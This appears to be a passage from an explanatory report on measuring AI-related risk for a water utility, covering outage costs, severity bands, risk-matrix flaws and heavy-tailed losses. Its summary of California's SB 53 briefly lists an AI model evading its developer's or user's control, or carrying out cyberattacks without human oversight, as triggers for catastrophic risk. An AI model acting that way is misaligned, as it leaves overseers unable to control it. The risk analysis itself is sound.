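Here P is the price of water ($6.13 per 1,000 gallons), Q is normal use (160 gallons per person per day) and B is the minimum for drinking and basic sanitation (6.6 gallons). FEMA sets the elasticity η at −0.41, which means a 1% price rise reduces use by about 0.41%. The formula gives $66, and FEMA adds $8 for bottled water to cover the minimum.

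Residents normally pay about $1 a day for those 160 gallons. The loss is much larger because people would pay far more to keep the last few gallons than to keep watering the lawn. That makes the result extremely sensitive to η. An elasticity of −0.5 would give $23 instead of $66, and −0.3 would give about $715. The $138 works well as a convention for comparing applicants' projects, but it is weak evidence of what a particular city would lose.

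At FEMA's rate, the burst main would cost the city of 250,000 people $34.5 million if repairs took one day, $103.5 million for three days, and $483 million for two weeks. The $500 million disaster in the utility's table is about as bad as two weeks without water. The table has no row for a one-day or three-day outage, although both seem more likely.

The length of the outage needs a distribution as well. If the utility expects a 50% chance of a one-day repair, a 40% chance of a three-day repair and a 10% chance of a two-week repair, the average cost is about $107 million. That is three times the cost of the most likely repair, and nearly half of it comes from the 10% chance of a two-week repair.

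#### How the cost grows with time

FEMA assigns the same dollar value to each day without water, which is convenient but probably wrong. A six-hour failure might barely affect a city with a day's supply in its tanks, while a restaurant that survives three days without water might not survive 14. For electricity, FEMA values a household's day without power at twice what the household would pay to avoid a 12-hour outage, but it acknowledges research showing that the value does not rise in proportion to time.

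For blackouts there is better evidence. Sue Wing, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Method to estimate the economy-wide consequences*, asked customers of an Illinois electricity company how they would cope with long, widespread outages. They might rent a generator, for instance, or move production elsewhere. The researchers then fed the answers into a model of the regional economy, which also covered losses in nearby areas that still had power. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory that worked on the study, gives these results for the company's territory:

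| Length of blackout | Lost economic output | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 3 days | $3.7 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 14 days | $15.2 billion | $1.1 billion |

The first day is the most expensive, and each later day adds roughly $1 billion. Multiplying the first day's loss by 14 would give $25.2 billion, about two thirds too high. The difference may be partly because people adapt. Adapting also costs money, and the USC Price School, another participant, points out that blackout studies typically omit this cost.

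These figures measure economic output, so they don't include deaths or the hardship of two weeks without power. The total harm could grow faster than the figures in the table. The results also don't necessarily apply to water outages, because a factory can rent a generator more easily than it can replace its water supply.

Utilities can estimate the cost of local blackouts of up to 24 hours with Berkeley Lab's free Interruption Cost Estimate Calculator. Berkeley Lab (2026) released a new version in February, after surveys that covered 30 electricity distribution territories. The costs of large blackouts are much less certain. Gonzales, Ito and Reguant, who studied a nationwide blackout in Chile, write that the economic impacts of such events "remain largely unknown".

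### What counts as a catastrophe

Money and deaths are different units, and assessors often use bands to put them on one scale. These are the top three of the Delphi study's five levels, next to the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced AI models:

| Level | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi study: substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million |
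| Delphi study: severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion |
| Delphi study: catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |
| SB 53: catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |

A $50 billion loss falls in a gap between the severe and catastrophic bands on the study's scale. Saeri and colleagues explain that they originally started the catastrophic band at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion during a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, but they did not raise the top of the severe band to match. The scale for property damage has the same gap, but the scale for deaths does not.

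An expert who expected a $50 billion loss would have had to round it up or down, and that rounding could affect how many risks reached a 10% chance of catastrophe. False information, for example, had a 12.8% chance. If three of those percentage points stood for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, moving them to the severe band would bring its chance below 10%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% threshold.

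California's threshold is far lower. An accident that killed 60 people would exceed it, but would count as only "substantial" in the Delphi study. A $2 billion loss would also exceed it, and would count as "severe" in the study. The law's threshold of 50 people was open to negotiation, and an analysis for the California Assembly describes an earlier version of the bill that set it at 100.

The size of the harm is only part of California's test. Under the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

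- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

California's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover advice that is simply wrong. If the control-room assistant recommended the wrong pressure and 60 people died because an operator followed the advice, this would not count as a catastrophic risk under the law, however likely it was. The "single incident" condition could exclude other large losses. If the same faulty model cost 1,000 utilities $2 million each in unrelated accidents, the total would be $2 billion, but no single accident would come near the threshold. A utility that used California's definition for its own risk assessment would leave out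 most of the risks it faces.

### Converting everything into dollars

To combine deaths and repair bills in one total, an analyst needs to put a dollar value on a death. FEMA uses $12.5 million, which it calls the value of a statistical life. The idea is that if 10,000 people would each pay $1,250 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $12.5 million to prevent one expected death.

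The thresholds above also imply prices for harm to people, if one treats the two figures in each pair as equivalent. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion imply $20 million per person. The Delphi study's thresholds of a million deaths and $100 billion imply $100,000 per death. At FEMA's price, a million deaths would come to $12.5 trillion, 125 times the study's financial threshold. Nobody intended either pair as an exchange rate, but an expert who rates a risk as "catastrophic" may have either harm in mind, and readers can't tell which.

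The main argument for using one unit is that people have to choose between projects. The Washington Military Department's *Seismic Infrastructure BCA Guidance*, which helps communities in Washington State assess earthquake projects, recommends expressing losses in dollars so that people can compare them with the project's cost and with other projects. These choices can imply a price for a life even when nobody states one. A utility that rejects a $30 million safeguard expected to save one life has valued that life at less than $30 million, and it may value lives quite differently in its next decision without noticing.

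Critics can object that a single total lets savings cancel out deaths. If a death is valued at $12.5 million, an assistant that saved $20 million a year in running costs and killed one person a year would count as a net benefit of $7.5 million a year. The utility would collect the savings, and somebody else would die. This objection is serious when the total is used to judge whether a risk is acceptable, but much weaker when it is used to choose between two safeguards.

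Harm to rights and institutions is even harder to estimate. Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression. Their scale puts it at the same level as 1 to 99 casualties, and puts global authoritarian lock-in (a dictatorship that nobody can remove) at the same level as more than a million deaths, though they concede that lock-in might be closer to 100 million. Economists can observe what people pay for safer cars, but they have no similar purchases to observe for small reductions in the chance of a permanent dictatorship.

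However, a harm that no one has priced can be counted as zero. FEMA found no research on what households would pay to keep their sewage service, so its standard value for losing that service is $0, although it thinks the true value is unlikely to be zero. The Delphi study had a similar problem with the welfare of AI systems. None of its ten kinds of harm covered AI systems, experts found the question hard to answer, and the risk received low ratings. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that the risk is unimportant.

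A sensible compromise is to report the original units first and convert only those with a defensible price. The utility might describe its disaster as two deaths, 3.5 million person-days without water and $20 million of repairs. At FEMA's prices, this comes to $528 million. A reader who thinks a life is worth twice as much can recalculate the total as $553 million, a difference that would rarely change a decision. The utility would describe any damage to rights or public trust in words next to the total.

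### When one cause raises both likelihood and severity

Multiplying the average likelihood by the average consequence can go wrong in the same way as multiplying the average number of attackers by their average chance of success. Suppose dry years and flood years are equally likely:

| Kind of year | Chance of an accident | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.001 | $1 million | $1,000 |
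| Flood | 0.1 | $100 million | $10 million |
| Average | 0.0505 | $50.5 million | about $5.0 million |

The true expected loss is the average of the last column, about $5.0 million a year. An analyst who multiplied the average chance by the average loss would get 0.0505 × $50.5 million, or about $2.55 million. This is about half the true figure because it pairs the $100 million loss with a chance of about 5% instead of the 10% chance in a flood year.

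The missing amount is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

average of (p × c) = (average p × average c) + covariance of p and c

Here the covariance is about $2.45 million. If likelihood and severity are unrelated, it is zero and the shortcut works.

A flood could easily raise both the likelihood and the consequences of an accident. The operators ask the assistant questions that nobody tested it on, and they have less time to check the answers. If a main bursts, the outage lasts longer because the repair crews are already busy and the roads are under water. Likelihood and consequences can also rise together when many sites rely on one model, because a single fault could cause accidents at all of them at once and leave too few crews to respond.

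The error is much larger when the bad condition is rare. If only one year in 100 were a flood year, the true expected loss would be about $101,000 a year, but the product of the averages would be about $4,000, too low by a factor of 25.

Whether an analyst makes this mistake depends on where the loss figure comes from. In a long record of real accidents, nearly all would have happened in flood years, so the average loss per accident would be about $99 million. Multiplying that by 0.0505 gives the right answer. The mistake happens when one team estimates the chance of an accident in an average year, another estimates the damage in an average year, and a third multiplies the two.

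The analyst can avoid the error by calculating the expected loss for each condition and then averaging the results, as in the table's last column. In a simulation, the computer should first draw the kind of year and then draw a likelihood and a loss that fit it. In a Bayesian network, the flood gets its own node, with arrows to the likelihood and the loss.

Likelihood and severity can also move in opposite directions, often because people take more care when more is at stake. Suppose operators accept the assistant's advice on minor valves without much thought but check every recommendation about the main twice. If half the utility's years involved a 0.1 chance of a $1 million accident and the other half a 0.001 chance of a $100 million one, the true expected loss would be $100,000 a year. Multiplying the averages, which are the same as before, would still give $2.55 million, and the utility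 might reject a good system because of this overestimate.

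## How risk matrices and scores rank hazards wrongly

Many organisations put each hazard into one of a few likelihood bands and one of a few severity bands, then look up its priority on a grid called a risk matrix, without ever multiplying a probability by a loss in dollars. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) reports that the World Health Organization has adopted such matrices for keeping drinking water safe, so a water utility that installs an AI assistant may well have a matrix already.

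The example utility might use a 5×5 matrix with these bands:

| Score | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.1% a year | Under $10,000 |
| 2 | 0.1–1% a year | $10,000–$100,000 |
| 3 | 1–10% a year | $100,000–$1 million |
| 4 | 10–100% a year | $1 million–$100 million |
| 5 | At least once a year | Over $100 million |

The assessor multiplies the two scores. A result of 5 or less is green (acceptable), 6 to 12 is yellow (needs monitoring), and 15 or more is red (needs fixing before anyone uses the assistant).

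The ordinary error happens twice a year and costs $20,000 each time, so it scores 5 × 2 = 10 and is yellow. The $500 million disaster happens once in 5,000 years, so it scores 1 × 5 = 5 and is green. The utility would deal with the error first, although the disaster's expected annual loss is 2.5 times as large.

The scores can also hide the benefit of a safeguard. The extra training for operators, worth $70,000 a year, would cut ordinary errors from two a year to one, and the disaster from once in 5,000 years to once in 10,000. Both hazards would stay in the same bands, so their scores would still be 10 and 5. A manager who looked only at the matrix would conclude that the training had achieved nothing. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the best-known critique of the method, argues that organisations cannot allocate money effectively using these categories.

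### Range compression

Two other hazards show how large the mistakes can be. One has a 9% chance a year of costing $90 million, and the other has an 11% chance of costing $1.1 million:

| Hazard | Score | Colour | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% chance of $90 million | 3 × 4 = 12 | Yellow | $8.1 million a year |
| 11% chance of $1.1 million | 4 × 4 = 16 | Red | $121,000 a year |

The red hazard's expected loss is about 67 times smaller than the other hazard's. Both losses get the same rating because they fall in the band from $1 million to $100 million, even though one is 82 times the other. But the likelihoods, 9% and 11%, are rated a full step apart because they fall on opposite sides of a border. Cox calls giving the same rating to very different risks "range compression."

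A US military standard can produce the same kind of error. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats Cox's example of applying it to two fuel leaks. The first leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but an ounce counts as negligible and 10 pounds as marginal or critical. The standard therefore rates the first leak a medium risk and the second a high risk, even though the first spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

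### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

Cox also asked which colourings would at least avoid the worst errors. His results treat risk as likelihood times severity. The blog post Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains his three conditions:

- **Weak consistency:** every hazard in a red cell has a higher risk than every hazard in a green cell.
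- **Betweenness:** a small increase in likelihood and severity cannot take a hazard straight from green to red.
- **Consistent colouring:** hazards with equal risk get the same colour. No matrix can fully achieve this, because lines of equal risk are curved and the borders of the cells are straight, so Cox applies the condition only to red and green, and only approximately.

These conditions determine most of a matrix's colouring. For example, a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and two neighbouring cells cover likelihoods from 0.4 to 0.6, with the green cell covering severities from 0.4 to 0.6 and the red cell covering severities from 0.6 to 0.8. A hazard near the green cell's top corner has a risk of 0.59 × 0.59, or about 0.35. One near the red cell's bottom corner has a risk of 0.41 × 0.61, or about 0.25. The red hazard has the lower risk,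 which violates weak consistency.

The bottom row can't contain a red cell either. Likelihoods there can be arbitrarily close to zero, so some hazards in the row have almost no risk, and less risk than many hazards in the green corner. The same argument applies to severity in the left-hand column.

Under all three conditions, the bottom row and left column must be green, and the row and column next to them can't contain any red. A 3×3 matrix with three colours then has only one permissible colouring, with five green cells, three yellow and one red. A 4×4 matrix also has only one, and Krisper notes that a 5×5 matrix has two.

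The utility's matrix has green and red cells in permissible places, but it still breaks weak consistency because its top severity band has no upper limit. A $500 million accident expected once in 2,000 years would be rated green, with an expected loss of $250,000 a year. The 11% chance of losing $1.1 million is rated red, although its expected loss is only $121,000 a year.

A matrix can meet the conditions and still be imprecise. If a 5×5 matrix has likelihood bands of 20 percentage points each and severities up to $500 million, its green bottom row can include a 19% annual chance of losing $500 million, which is an expected loss of $95 million a year. The conditions guarantee only that any risk rated red is worse than any risk rated green.

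Few matrices seem to follow the rules. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, describes a review in which most of the papers examined contained inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. According to the magazine, many practitioners use whatever bands their company's documents specify.

Even in a consistent matrix, the colours settle which of two hazards is larger only if one is red and the other green. If hazards are equally likely to land in any cell, the chance of this in the 3×3 matrix is

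2 × (1/9) × (5/9) = 12%

The 4×4 matrix, which has four red cells and seven green, can correctly and unambiguously compare 22% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Cox's abstract puts the share for typical matrices at less than 10%. The share for a real list could be higher or lower, because it depends on the matrix and on how the hazards are spread.

### Worse than a coin toss

A matrix that can't separate most pairs may still be better than nothing. Cox showed that it can also be worse than nothing if the more severe hazards are the rarer ones. Vatanpour and colleagues describe his example, a 2×2 matrix in which a hazard is a low risk if both its frequency and its severity are low, and a medium risk if only one of them is. The hazards all lie on a falling line:

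frequency = z − severity

If z is 0.75 and each scale switches from low to high at 0.5, the matrix gives these results:

| Severity | Frequency | Rating | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |

Every hazard rated medium has a risk below 0.125, and every hazard rated low has a risk of at least 0.125. Someone who used the ratings to pick the riskier of a medium and a low hazard would be wrong every time, while someone who picked at random would be right half the time.

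Real hazards rarely lie exactly on such a line, but their likelihood and consequence are usually negatively correlated. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that the most serious accidents are rare because organisations have already worked to prevent them. The utility's two scenarios fit this pattern, and its 5×5 matrix ranks them in the wrong order.

### A test with blood infections

Vatanpour and colleagues looked for this problem in real data. They took 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from blood transfusions and placed each on a matrix. The frequencies, mostly from blood donors between 1987 and 1996, ranged from less than one in a million to 90%. The researchers rated the severities themselves, using criteria from Britain's National Health Service, and gave them values from 10 to 100,000. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, so Cox's warning applied.

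The matrix nevertheless put the infections in the right order by colour. When the researchers multiplied frequency by severity, Epstein–Barr virus, which was yellow, had a risk of 90, and the green infections had risks from 0.003 to 3. But this means the matrix gave the same colour to risks that differed by a factor of 1,000.

To find a reversal, the researchers had to fit a curve to the 12 infections and use it to generate four hypothetical ones. Two of these were yellow, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while the TT virus was green despite its higher risk of 3 in the data and 10 on the curve.

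This is evidence that reversals are possible with realistic numbers, but not that they are common. It was also a fairly easy test for the matrix. The bands were logarithmic, one of the fixes critics recommend, and the researchers used their own severity ratings both to place each infection on the matrix and to calculate the "actual" risks. If those ratings were wrong, both rankings would be wrong.

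### What "unlikely" means

Many matrices label their bands with words that people interpret differently. Krisper reports that different standards attach different probabilities to these words, and that people tend to misinterpret them even when a standard defines them exactly. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard on risk assessment that lists "significant variation between raters" among the limitations of matrices.

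If the utility's bands had no numbers, one engineer might use "unlikely" for a 0.5% yearly chance and another might use it for 5%. These chances rate 2 and 3 on the numbered scale, so a $500 million accident would score 10 at the lower chance and 15 at the higher. The engineers could therefore use the same word for a yellow hazard and a red one.

Giving both a word and a number doesn't always help. In the blood study's criteria, the top frequency band is for events that "will undoubtedly happen", but it starts at 10%. Assessors could therefore disagree about whether an event with a 15% chance belongs in that band, depending on whether they go by the words or the number.

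Krisper finds a similar problem in ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars. One exposure level covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more. It isn't clear which level applies to a situation that arises six times a year. The choice can be expensive, because dropping from the strictest safety level to the one below can halve the work of developing a product. An engineer under pressure to save money therefore has a reason to choose the lower exposure level, and the standard's wording is vague enough to allow it.

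### Splitting one hazard into ten

An assessor can also lower the scores without changing any estimate. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that the assistant's advice leads to a chemical overdose at one of the utility's ten treatment plants, at a cost of $5 million. As one hazard, this scores 4 × 4 = 16 and is red. If the assessor lists each plant separately, each has a 2% chance and scores 3 × 4 = 12:

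| How the assessor lists it | Score | Colour | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard | 16 | Red | $1 million a year |
| Ten hazards | 12 each | All yellow | $1 million a year |

If the utility has to fix only red hazards, it can now start using the assistant with no further work. This can happen without anyone intending it, because listing each plant separately looks more careful and may well be better for deciding what to repair.

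Expected loss avoids the problem because the ten amounts add up to the same total, but scores don't add up this way. According to the standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote, users can't say how many low risks equal a medium one.

Splitting matters especially for general-purpose AI, because people use one model for many purposes and there is no natural way to count its hazards. The taxonomy behind the Delphi study sorts 1,725 documented risks into 24 categories and groups those into seven broader ones. An organisation that scored the seven broad categories would tend to get higher scores than one that scored the 24, and one that scored all 1,725 risks separately might rate almost none of them red.

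Merging hazards can reverse the effect, but the colours then depend on how far the assessor chooses to merge. A regulator could limit this choice by specifying the unit to assess, such as all harm from one AI system at one utility in a year.

### Arithmetic with ranks

The utility's scores of 1 to 5 are ordinal, so they give the order of the levels but not the distance between them. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Krisper observes that nobody would try to multiply "high risk" by "low severity", but that doing so seems reasonable once numbers replace the words.

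The numbers are arbitrary, and changing them can change a hazard's score and rank even when nothing about the assistant has changed. The utility could number its severity bands 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead of 1 to 5 without changing their order. The ordinary error would still score 5 × 2 = 10, but the disaster would score 1 × 16 = 16 and move into first place. If the utility instead numbered both scales from 0 to 4, the disaster would score 0 × 4 = 0, as if it could never happen.

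Wolters Kluwer, which sells safety software, finds the same mistake in guidance from Britain's civil aviation regulator. The scores in the regulator's example matrix imply that a "remote" chance of a "hazardous" event is twice as risky as an "improbable" chance of a "major" one, but ordinal ratings give only an order, so they can't show that one risk is twice another.

#### Risk priority numbers

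Engineers in many industries use a version with three factors. In failure mode and effects analysis, they list the ways in which a product or process can fail. They rate each from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, and multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number. At the utility, the ratings might look like this:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
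|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant recommends a lethal chemical dose | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Assistant mislabels a column in a monthly report | 3 | 5 | 5 | 75 |

Krisper attributes part of the misranking to the severity scale, which rates annoyances, the loss of minor functions, the loss of main functions and danger to people together from 1 to 10. Multiplying by that rating makes danger to people count as only a few times worse than an annoyance.

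Krisper also objects that easier detection lowers the risk priority number without making the hazard less severe. This is true, but detection can still reduce the risk if it comes before the harm. The control-room operators catch 99% of harmful recommendations, and without them the expected loss would be 100 times larger. The main problem is that the detection rating doesn't measure how much detection reduces the risk. A drop in the rating from 2 to 1 halves the risk priority number whether the share of missed errors falls from 10% to 9% or from 10% to 0.1%.

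#### The Delphi study's average severities

Saeri and colleagues averaged severity ranks from 1 to 5, which causes a similar problem. A risk certain to cause "substantial" harm would average 3, and so would a risk with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe.

Two of the study's results show how much this can hide:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval for that chance |
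|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The averages differ by less than 2%, but the chance of catastrophe is about two thirds higher for dangerous capabilities than for false information. If each catastrophe cost $100 billion, the minimum financial loss for that level, catastrophes alone would add $21.5 billion to the expected loss from dangerous capabilities and $12.8 billion to that from false information. The intervals overlap slightly, so some of the difference may reflect which experts took part.

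The average treats every step on the scale as equal, but the step from "substantial" to "severe" is a hundredfold increase in dollars. Averaging the levels is therefore more like averaging the logarithms of the losses. Like the geometric mean of the five experts' probabilities, it gives little weight to the largest values, which contribute most to the expected loss.

The same thing happens when Saeri and colleagues compare the futures with and without cost-effective mitigations. The mitigations lowered the average severity of each risk by only 0.36 to 0.53 points, but they cut the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by almost half, to 12%. The study reports both measures, but an organisation that copied only the averages into its own risk register would lose the probabilities, which are more useful.

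### What defenders say

People who use matrices often value them for reasons other than the ranking. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, writes that matrices prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating, keep workshops on track and focus attention on the most important risks. If an operator and a software engineer put the same hazard in different cells, they have to explain why, and one may know about a fault that the other doesn't. Vatanpour and colleagues also see matrices as useful for starting such discussions, provided people treat the results with scepticism.

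Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, answers Cox in more detail. He argues that critics choose badly designed matrices, including 2×2 ones that hardly anyone uses, and judge them without the other evidence a competent assessor would consider. He also says that merging overlapping risks usually shrinks a list of several hundred to 30 to 50, so a matrix doesn't need to separate hundreds of hazards. In the process set out in ISO 31000, organisations decide how to spend money at a later stage, not from the matrix's colours.

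Cox's worst case does depend on a very simple 2×2 matrix and an artificial set of hazards, but the utility's 25-cell matrix still ranks its two main scenarios in the wrong order. Merging overlapping risks makes sense, although it changes the scores.

The reply about spending depends on people using matrices as the standard intends. Pickering's *Risk matrices* lists other common uses, such as proposing and justifying actions and showing that a safeguard has worked. Someone could easily cite the disaster's green rating in a report as the reason for not buying a mechanical lock.

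Talbot also defends the tendency of scores to cluster in the middle of the scale. He cites Douglas Hubbard, a critic of matrices, who found that 75% of the scores in a set of information-technology projects were 3s or 4s. Critics see this as a bias against extreme ratings. Talbot replies that organisations ignore trivial risks and have already dealt with those that are both likely and severe, so most remaining risks belong in the middle. He may be right, but the matrix is then least useful where most hazards fall. If 75% of likelihood ratings and 75% of severity ratings were 3s or 4s, and the two ratings were independent, 56% of hazards would share just four of the 25 cells.

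Talbot's weakest argument is that many successful organisations use matrices, since many unsuccessful ones probably do too. Cox found little research that tested whether matrices improve decisions, and Talbot complains that there is little research on their benefits, so neither side has much evidence.

Cox and Talbot disagree about risk matrices, but Talbot quotes with approval Cox's recommendation to use them with caution and explain the judgements behind them. Krisper goes further and wants organisations to replace matrices with ranges and probability distributions.

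Krisper's proposal requires little more judgement than assessors already make, although the usual objection is that organisations have too little data for numbers. An assessor who puts the disaster in the lowest likelihood band has already judged that it happens less than once in 1,000 years. With a little more thought, she could write "between once in 1,000 and once in 20,000 years" and calculate an expected loss of between $25,000 and $500,000 a year. She would then see that the disaster could be a bigger problem than the ordinary errors. A colour is probably enough for minor hazards, such as a trip hazard in the car park.

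### Logarithmic bands

One repair keeps the grid but makes each band ten times as large as the one below it. Vatanpour and colleagues credit E. S. Levine with proposing logarithmic scales in 2012 as a remedy for range compression. The scores then have a definite meaning, but the assessor has to add them instead of multiplying, because

log(p × c) = log p + log c

The simplest way to number the bands is by powers of ten. A loss between $10,000 and $100,000 scores 4, because $10,000 is 10 to the power 4, and a frequency between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 a year scores −4. The four hazards from the start of this section then score as follows:

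| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Sum | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 0 | 4 | 4 | $40,000 a year |
| Disaster | −4 | 8 | 4 | $100,000 a year |
| 9% chance of $90 million | −2 | 7 | 5 | $8.1 million a year |
| 11% chance of $1.1 million | −1 | 6 | 5 | $121,000 a year |

Both reversals are now ties. A sum of 4 means an expected loss between $10,000 and $1 million, and a sum of 5 means one between $100,000 and $10 million. If two sums differ by two or more, the hazard with the higher sum always has the larger expected loss. If they differ by one, the ranking can still be wrong, and hazards with the same sum can differ in expected loss by a factor of almost 100.

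The repair also makes splitting easier to undo. The chemical overdose scores 5 as one hazard and 4 for each of the ten plants when it is split. Because one point now stands for a factor of ten, ten equal hazards that score 4 are together equivalent to one that scores 5. The utility still has to add up the ten risks before it compares the total with a limit.

Alberta's drinking-water programme takes a related approach. Its assessors give frequency and consequence numerical scores, then multiply them to place the hazard on the matrix. Vatanpour and colleagues think this probably avoids rankings that are worse than random, but only if the numbers are valid. If a score of 4 does not mean twice the harm of a 2, the product is no more meaningful than the utility's.

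### Matrices designed for AI

The *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022) is meant to make the matrix more cautious about severe harm. It combines severity, the number of people affected and likelihood into an overall score. A catastrophic harm to between 1 and 10,000 people counts as a high risk even if it is only "possible". If an assessor rates a harm as unlikely but its overall score is still moderate or high, experts and stakeholders should confirm the low likelihood.

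That check is a good idea because a low likelihood rating is often the least certain part of an assessment. But it would miss the utility's disaster, whose score of 5 is already green. The utility would need a stricter rule, such as checking the likelihood of every hazard that scores 5 for severity. The framework also has its own range compression, putting harm to one person in the same band as harm to 10,000.

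Wisakanto and colleagues give assessors likelihood levels that each cover a tenfold range and six levels of severity, from "marginal but non-trivial" to "globally catastrophic". A matrix converts each pair of likelihood and severity levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. Tables of examples help different assessors use the severity levels in the same way. A scam that steals about $20 million is an example of the lowest level, and damage equivalent to $500 billion is an example of the fourth.

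These examples make the severity levels much easier to apply than words alone, but they also show that a step in severity is larger than a step in likelihood. Going from $20 million to $500 billion is a 25,000-fold increase over three levels, or about 29-fold per level. For the risk levels to follow expected loss, one step in severity would have to count for about one and a half steps in likelihood. A matrix that weighted the steps equally would rank rare, severe harms too low. This calculation uses only two examples, which Wisakanto and colleagues meant as illustrations, not exact boundaries.

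The risk level also depends on the period assessed, which the framework lets assessors choose, such as one year or five. A 3% yearly chance becomes about 14% over five years, which is enough to move a hazard up a band when each band spans a factor of ten. Two assessors of the same AI system could therefore start from the same yearly estimates and reach different risk levels.

Wisakanto and colleagues criticise AI developers' own safety policies for sorting complex risks into a few coarse categories. Their matrix is coarse too, but its likelihood levels stand for ranges of probability, so a reader can check them against evidence. They accept less precision to cover more kinds of harm, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is reasonable for deciding which hazards to study further. To choose between two expensive safeguards, the utility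 would still need the probabilities and losses behind the levels.

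## Expected loss and rare catastrophes

Suppose the water utility replaces its matrix with an expected loss, multiplying the probability of each loss by its size in dollars. Critics may still object that this understates catastrophes. They might mean that the estimate leaves out the largest losses, that an average doesn't show how much losses vary, or that ruin should count for more than its dollar amount. The first is an error in the estimate, while the other two objections apply even if the estimate is correct.

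### Records that miss the largest losses

A distribution is heavy-tailed if rare, extreme losses make up much of its average. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = (m ÷ x)^α

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and the exponent α controls how quickly larger losses become rarer. If α is 1.1, losses above $100 million are about 12.6 times as rare as losses above $10 million. The average loss is m × α ÷ (α − 1) if α is greater than 1.

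Suppose serious AI accidents at waterworks cost at least $1 million each and follow this distribution with an exponent of 1.1. The average loss is $11 million, but the median is about $1.9 million, and 93% of losses are below the average. Half of the average comes from losses above $1 billion, which make up one loss in 2,000.

A regulator who collected 100 of these losses would have a 95% chance of seeing none above $1 billion. Records without such a loss average about $5.5 million per loss, half the true average, while the other 5% average about $118 million. These errors cancel out over many records, but the regulator has only one, and its average is probably too low.

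Deaths in war show the same pattern. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) examines conflicts that killed more than 10,000 people and estimates that the true average death toll is three to four times the recorded average. About 96% of these conflicts killed fewer people than the estimated average. The book offers the multiplier only as a general guideline, but it is a good reason not to conclude from a few peaceful decades that the average is low.

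Analysts can also remove the tail through the distribution they choose. FAIR, a widely used method for estimating cyber risk in dollars, often assumes distributions that are light-tailed or have an upper limit. Touzet and colleagues warn that this can understate extreme losses. A million simulated years may contain no catastrophe because the chosen distribution excludes it.

### Infinite averages

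A Pareto distribution has an infinite average if its exponent is 1 or less, because each tenfold range of losses adds at least as much to the average as the range below it. For example, losses between $10 million and $100 million add at least as much as losses between $1 million and $10 million.

Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect exponents that other researchers have estimated from real losses:

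| Kind of loss | Estimated exponent |
|---|---|
| Cyber incidents | 0.6–0.7 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6–0.7 |
| Cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta | about 0.85 |
| Banks' operational losses, such as fraud and system failures | 0.7–1.2 |
| Earthquakes | 0.6–1.5 |

No actual loss can be infinite, because the world contains a finite amount of money. Chen and Wang accept this, but reply that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, and that the average of recorded losses may keep rising as more losses come in. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) adds that nobody can be certain that any particular dataset came from such a model.

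The obvious repair is to set an upper limit on the loss. How well this works depends on the exponent. For losses of at least $1 million, counting anything above the limit as equal to the limit, the averages are:

| Upper limit | Average if α = 1.1 | Average if α = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $6.0 million | $30 million |
| $1 trillion | $8.5 million | $358 million |
| $100 trillion | $9.4 million | $1.8 billion |
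| None | $11 million | Infinite |

An analyst who is unsure of the limit can still give a useful average when the exponent is 1.1. When it is 0.65, in the middle of the range for cyber incidents, the average depends largely on the limit chosen. A report that gives an average cyber loss of $358 million should therefore state its assumed limit of $1 trillion.

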